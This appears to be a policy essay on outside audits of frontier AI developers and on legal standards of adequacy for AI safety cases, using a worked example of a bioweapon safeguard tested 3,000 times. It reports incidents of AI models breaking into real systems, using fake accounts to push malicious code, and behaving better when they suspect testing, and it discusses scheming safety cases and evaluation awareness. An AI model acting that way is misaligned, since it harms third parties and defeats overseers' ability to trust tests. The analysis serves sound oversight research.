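Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

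Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore did not concede that the July models had met the threshold.

### What other outside reviews have found

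The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with developers. In August 2026 it reported on an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

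The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards it puts on models for general release. But the incident showed what the model might attempt without those safeguards.

Anthropic and AISI later investigated and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If models behave well mainly when they notice a test, good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report.

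Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to hand over to METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). METR had not yet seen the evidence. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

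Most outside reviews cover one company or one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act without permission. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

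METR (2026) prefers these periodic reviews of a whole company to checks on a single model before release. A pre-release check can involve little independent testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on a questionnaire, one interview and Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests itself over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

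Reviewers can also miss problems outside the scope of their review. The August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, but METR's two reviews covered other sections.

### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts regularly check developers' safety and security claims, using confidential information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

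Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
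| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on one document from the company, so it would rank low on this scale. METR's eleven-week assessment came closer to AAL-2, at least on the one question it covered.

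To discourage box-ticking, the proposal would also have auditors choose their own measures and state what would make a finding invalid, because a new model or a software change can make it out of date within days. Companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A new body would supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

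Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. That does not make the proposal wrong, and Brundage and colleagues recommend finding ways to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements and apply agreed accounting rules, but an AI auditor might establish that a developer ran its alignment tests honestly and still not know whether the tests measured alignment. Even AAL-4 would rule out deception by the company but not a mistake that the company and the auditor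 shared. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that more researchers can work out what good evidence looks like, though Anthropic's redactions show how difficult it will be to make the evidence public.

### Review by invitation and review by law

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What the company agrees to share | Unpaid, but the company can redact confidential information | Public criticism |
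| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to provide | Government body | Public criticism |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to a model | Public authority | Order, withdrawal or fine |
| California's attorney general | Published documents, and others through legal proceedings | Elected official | Up to $1 million per violation |

When a review is voluntary, the company decides how much the reviewer may see. METR planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR back twice when METR needed more data, but OpenAI could have refused, whereas the AI Office could have formally demanded the data.

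A company can, however, volunteer more than the law requires. The journalist 春夏冬 reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, and agreed not to veto their published analysis (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). California's attorney general does not routinely get comparable access.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few people and too many ties to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant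 with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic could keep using and selling its models after METR called its evidence inadequate, whereas a drug company in the same position would have to wait to sell its drug. The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But a reviewer that can lose its access has a reason to word its findings carefully, and outsiders can't know what it would have written without that pressure.

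Regulators with legal powers still face a shortage of people who can do this work. The European AI Office already receives technical help from METR, so a regulator may rely on largely the same experts as the companies do.

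## Which standards of adequacy could apply to a frontier AI safety case?

A regulator could already require a frontier AI developer to explain its reasoning, test the system it is about to release, and look for missing information. It could also have outsiders repeat the most important tests, if the developer gave them enough access. A requirement to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would be harder to apply, because nobody has settled how much AI risk is tolerable. A rule that allowed no reasonable scientific doubt about safety would probably block any model whose safety depends on safeguards. The choice of standard matters because the EU's Code of Practice gives a regulator no independent standard for acceptable risk.

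### The proposals and their critics

Buhl and colleagues made one of the early proposals for frontier AI safety cases in 2024, when only four companies had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing risk. Many of these plans set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to explain why staying below a threshold made each system safe enough. They thought that writing out the argument would expose gaps, and that developers could choose the methods that suited each system. They acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

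Safety engineers have since complained that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers mostly argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it just before release. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from before they train a model until they retire it. They warn that a safety case may otherwise become "paper safety", or box-ticking.

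Bloomfield and Rushby are more worried about the evidence. Engineers do not understand in detail how a large AI model works, so they test it from the outside, for example by red teaming, where people try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods deliver "very low confidence". The most critical systems need failure rates such as one in a billion per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot reach those rates by applying everyday methods more diligently. They would surround the model with simpler "guards" that check its behaviour and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

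However, a developer may not know before training what a general-purpose model will be able to do, so its early list of hazards will be less complete than that of an aircraft engine maker, whose product has a known job. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all, because engineers designed them for mature systems whose risks they could model.

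Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the clear argument and the decision to publish it, but found important gaps. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

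### A safeguard that nobody defeated

Suppose a developer has a chatbot capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon, and has built a safeguard to block requests for such help. Testers try 3,000 times to defeat the safeguard and never succeed. The developer concludes in its safety case that the risk is acceptable and prepares to release the chatbot.

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, so that is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. At that rate, about 100 of 100,000 attempts by the public would succeed. The true number may be zero, but the developer has not shown that. The developer would need about 300,000 tests without a success to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

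A success here means only that the chatbot gave an answer it should have withheld. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. If the chatbot gave 100 such answers a year, the chance of each leading to such an event would have to be below one in a billion. The 3,000 tests provide no evidence about that chance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk".

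### Reasoned consideration of the relevant risks

Under the test that American courts apply to agencies, the developer would have to consider each significant way its chatbot could cause harm, respond to contrary evidence, and explain how the evidence led to its decision. It would also have to consider alternatives, such as releasing the chatbot only to vetted users.

A judge with no technical training could apply much of this. A developer that wrote only that no attempt had succeeded, without considering how many attempts the public would make, would have ignored an important part of the problem, as the road safety agency did with airbags. The developer would probably pass if it did the calculation and explained why even 100 harmful answers would probably not lead to an attack, perhaps because an attacker would still need rare laboratory skills.

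The test worked for agencies partly because Congress had told them which effects to consider and opponents could read the assessment. AI developers have less guidance. The EU's Code names four dangers, but Feakins and colleagues point out that it is still unclear when a fault becomes a hazard that a safety case must cover. For example, someone must decide whether a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal in many harmless situations is already a hazard, or becomes one only when the fault could cause billions of dollars of damage.

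The DeepMind reviewers ran into this problem because the company had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also questioned DeepMind's assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. An accident is an imperfect comparison with deliberate deception, but this one shows that ordinary checks can miss a very harmful change.

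A developer could also have an AI model write a convincing explanation that its own managers do not understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the person who approves the release can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. In the safeguard case, a regulator might ask what would happen if the public made a million attempts. An executive who understood the figures would answer that up to about 1,000 could succeed. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

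### Evidence specific to the system

The European Commission fined Temu partly because Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce. By the same standard, an AI developer would have to test the model, safeguards and tools it plans to release. This should be easier for the developer than for a marketplace with millions of sellers, because the developer controls the product and can test it as often as its budget allows. The 3,000 attempts meet the standard if the testers used the version the public will get.

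The tested version may soon be replaced. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. After a month, the public would be using a version 30 updates later than the one tested. Most of these updates should strengthen the safeguard, but one might accidentally weaken it.

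The regulator therefore needs a rule about which changes require new evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case include a margin for some further training and for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. The developer would have to write a new safety case once the model exceeded that margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such a margin, although the EU's Code requires one.

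The evidence must also fit the setting where people use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. A frontier model may be used in thousands of products. A company that wanted to use one to write code for factory robots could not rely on 3,000 tests of a chatbot, and would need to make its own safety argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a fictional company in this position and concluded that it would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers do not currently provide to customers.

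### A duty to obtain missing information

The lack of proof that their facial recognition software was biased did not excuse South Wales Police. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to find out whether its tests resembled real attacks, not just assume that they did.

Clymer and colleagues say that test requests should represent what attackers would really ask for. The testers should be more capable on average than the novices the safeguard is meant to stop, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The developer should also measure how long testers spend looking for a weakness, since a count of attempts can mislead. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If each of the 3,000 tests was a two-minute exchange, together they took 100 hours, which one determined person could spend in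 those weeks.

Real attempts are not independent either, because someone who finds a way past the safeguard may publish it. Thousands of people could then succeed with the same trick, and the calculation based on 1 in 1,000 would no longer apply.

The developer should also disclose every series of tests it ran. A safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 attempts. If the developer ran ten such series, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could mislead the regulator by reporting only that one.

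*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a related problem. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid even if the developer checks the result after every test and chooses when to stop. In a trial on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which had failed in hundreds of different ways, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%.

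The guarantee holds only if the developer draws its tests from real use, or knows how they differ from it and can limit that difference. A developer can meet this condition for ordinary coding tasks by sampling past requests. It knows much less about how future attackers will behave, particularly after it fixes the weaknesses they know about.

A developer could learn more from the tests it already has. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use about 1,000 test queries to predict the worst behaviour in a deployment of 100,000 queries. Even a query that gets a harmless answer in testing has a small chance of producing a harmful one each time someone repeats it. The method estimates these chances and projects how high the largest will be in a bigger set of queries. The forecasts are imperfect and can depend heavily on which test queries the developer chose.

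Some missing information may be impossible to obtain at present. For example, a model may behave better during a test because it suspects it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning showed this suspicion and in 39% when it did not. If every test of the safeguard had made the chatbot suspicious and the same ratio applied, the upper bound of 100 successes would rise to about 160. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways.

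*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Evaluation awareness is also difficult to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches on open models and found that their results were barely correlated, so a reassuring score on one would not rule out the problem.

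The police in Cardiff could have run a simple test for bias, but no test that simple would show how a model behaves when it detects no oversight. A fair version of the duty would require the developer to make its tests as realistic as it reasonably can and to report any remaining doubt. The safeguard's developer fails this standard if it stopped at 3,000 attempts without investigating who made them or how they compared with real attacks.

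### No reasonable scientific doubt

The safeguard case leaves reasonable doubt, so it clearly fails the test that the European Court of Justice applied to cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea. The developer's own figures leave open the possibility of 100 successful attacks. Even 300,000 tests without a successful attack would leave doubt about whether the tests resembled real attacks.

In the Wadden Sea, the authorities had a defined site with known species and conservation objectives, and biologists could survey the seabed. A frontier model has no comparable boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby also say the field lacks the theories that would take an assessor "from something measured to something useful". The DeepMind reviewers faced this problem when they judged tests of Gemini's ability to act covertly. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not perform these tasks at the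 level of the best humans, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked this ability in real use.

A developer might instead meet the standard by arguing that its model lacks something the harm requires. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. A developer could similarly try to build a chatbot that had never learned the dangerous biology. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the training data can achieve this for some complex scientific knowledge, though the filters make mistakes. The resulting chatbot would also be less useful to medical researchers.

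The best reason for such a strict rule is that nobody could reverse a pandemic. But the rule would stop almost every release if it applied to every possible harm. The EU limits the rule to protected habitats, and an AI regulator could limit it to a few catastrophic dangers. The regulator would then have to define those dangers precisely, and might still block safe models.

### As low as reasonably practicable

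Under ALARP, the developer would have to show what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it had not done so. The 3,000 tests provide no evidence of either. The case fails unless the developer also lists the further safeguards it considered and compares their costs with their benefits.

Suppose a second filter would cost £1 million a year and stop half of the remaining successes. If there were 100 successes a year and each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 1,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 0.1 deaths a year. Preventing half of that would be worth about £113,000 at HSE's value for a prevented death. The filter would cost almost nine times its benefit, so the developer might be allowed to refuse it. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the filter would prevent five expected deaths a year, worth £11.3 million, and the developer would have to buy it.

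Nobody has enough data to choose between those two guesses. HSE can use accident records for many ordinary workplace hazards, but Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data on rare and severe AI harms are sparse or missing. Risk assessors sometimes ask experts for estimates instead, but researchers have barely studied how well that works for frontier AI.

British regulators also have official limits on tolerable risk, which AI regulators lack. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries and finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those four. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which do not set a maximum probability for a given harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance and called the developer's references to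 "appropriate" or "acceptable" risk vague and discretionary. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

Feakins and colleagues raise the harder problem that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm might seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP could help, but if the harm really were infinite, no finite cost would be grossly disproportionate. To use the calculation, a regulator would have to put a finite value on extinction, which many people would reject.

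ALARP may work better for narrower uses of AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes comparing a complex model with the alternatives for a particular safety-critical task, counting the expected harm from its mistakes and the benefits of using it. For example, an engineer who wants to use a neural network to monitor a bridge can compare it with existing inspections.

A regulator could also rely on good practice, as HSE does, and require the second filter if similar developers already used one. This avoids estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but works badly if the whole industry is careless. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if developers judge their models against competitors' models, the total risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing.

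### Independent testing

The European Commission could check Temu's products because its testers could buy them as ordinary customers and compare them with existing safety rules. Anyone can also test a chatbot once it is public. Before release, outsiders need the developer's cooperation unless the law gives them access. The safeguard case fails this standard if the only evidence is the developer's report of its own tests.

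A small independent test would not add much if it used the same methods as the developer. If the safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, another 300 similar attempts have only a 26% chance of producing a failure. Outside testers are more useful if they try attacks the developer did not think of. According to Ziosi and colleagues, tests of a model's outputs alone can miss risks, so outside testers may also need to see more than the chatbot's answers.

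Secrecy makes the developer's tests hard to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) considers a claim that a model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards. To check it, an outsider would need the attempts, the principles the developer trained the model to follow, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the attempts and the scoring rules. They have a good reason to protect the attempts, which could help an attacker, but much less reason to hide the scoring rules. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a developer should say publicly that confidential evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

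Those reviewers must also be independent. In many early audits, the developer selected and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine, and could sometimes block publication. Ziosi and colleagues describe possible remedies, including public funding, a legal right to publish criticism, and having the regulator assign a different auditor from a list each time.

Independent review also takes time. The six DeepMind reviewers spent about four person-months on a single document, with little help from the company, and did not know whether the review could be done faster. A developer that updates its safeguards daily would have changed them many times before the review ended.

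| Standard | Does the safeguard case meet it? | What would strengthen it most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned consideration | Only with an explanation of why up to 100 successes would be acceptable | A forecast of real attempts and their consequences |
| System-specific evidence | Yes, if testers used the version for release | New tests after important updates |
| Duty to obtain missing information | No, if the developer did not compare its tests with real attacks | Abler testers with weeks to find a weakness |
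| No reasonable scientific doubt | No | Proof that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge |
| ALARP | No, without a study of further safeguards | Costs and benefits of each rejected safeguard |
| Independent testing | No | Outsiders using their own methods |

### Does uncertainty call for more trust in the developer?

An AI developer could ask for the same deference the US Supreme Court gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the nuclear waste case. The developer's staff know the model better than any regulator does, and there is no agreed method for proving it safe. Buhl and colleagues support a moderate version of this argument, because they think safety cases benefit from drawing on the developer's expertise. A less expert regulator could also make things worse. Fingleton says British inspectors nearly did so when they suggested alternatives to a reactor's fuel pool.

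But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a mandate from Congress and did not sell reactors, while a developer that judges its own model stands to profit from the release. The DeepMind reviewers cite conflicting incentives as a reason for outside review, along with confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. If the developer must also prove its model safe, as Buhl and colleagues propose, uncertainty should count against the developer.

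The developer would have trouble earning deference even under the Court's standard. The nuclear regulator had at least studied how its waste repository might fail before assuming that it would never leak. A developer that saw no successes in 3,000 attempts and simply treated the risk as zero would not have done a comparable study.

A regulator could reasonably defer on technical choices, such as how to score the chatbot's answers, if the developer explained them and disclosed its unfavourable results. It has much less reason to defer on how much risk the public should accept. Google DeepMind takes a similar view of which harms count as severe, calling that question "the purview of society" in a passage the reviewers quote.

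The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. Counting attempts instead of hours looks like a technical choice, but it makes the safeguard seem much stronger. A regulator with less expertise might not notice. It could ask independent experts to write the best argument against release, like the three "counter-cases" the DeepMind reviewers wrote to attack different parts of the company's argument. The regulator could then compare the two arguments instead of having to find every weakness itself.

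A court or regulator could also defer more when a mistake would be easy to correct. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. If the developer first released the chatbot to a group of vetted users likely to make only 1,000 attempts to defeat the safeguard, the same test results would imply at most about one success. The developer could then compare real attempts with its tests before deciding on a wider release. But vetted users would probably behave better than attackers, so even a successful trial would leave some doubt about a public launch.
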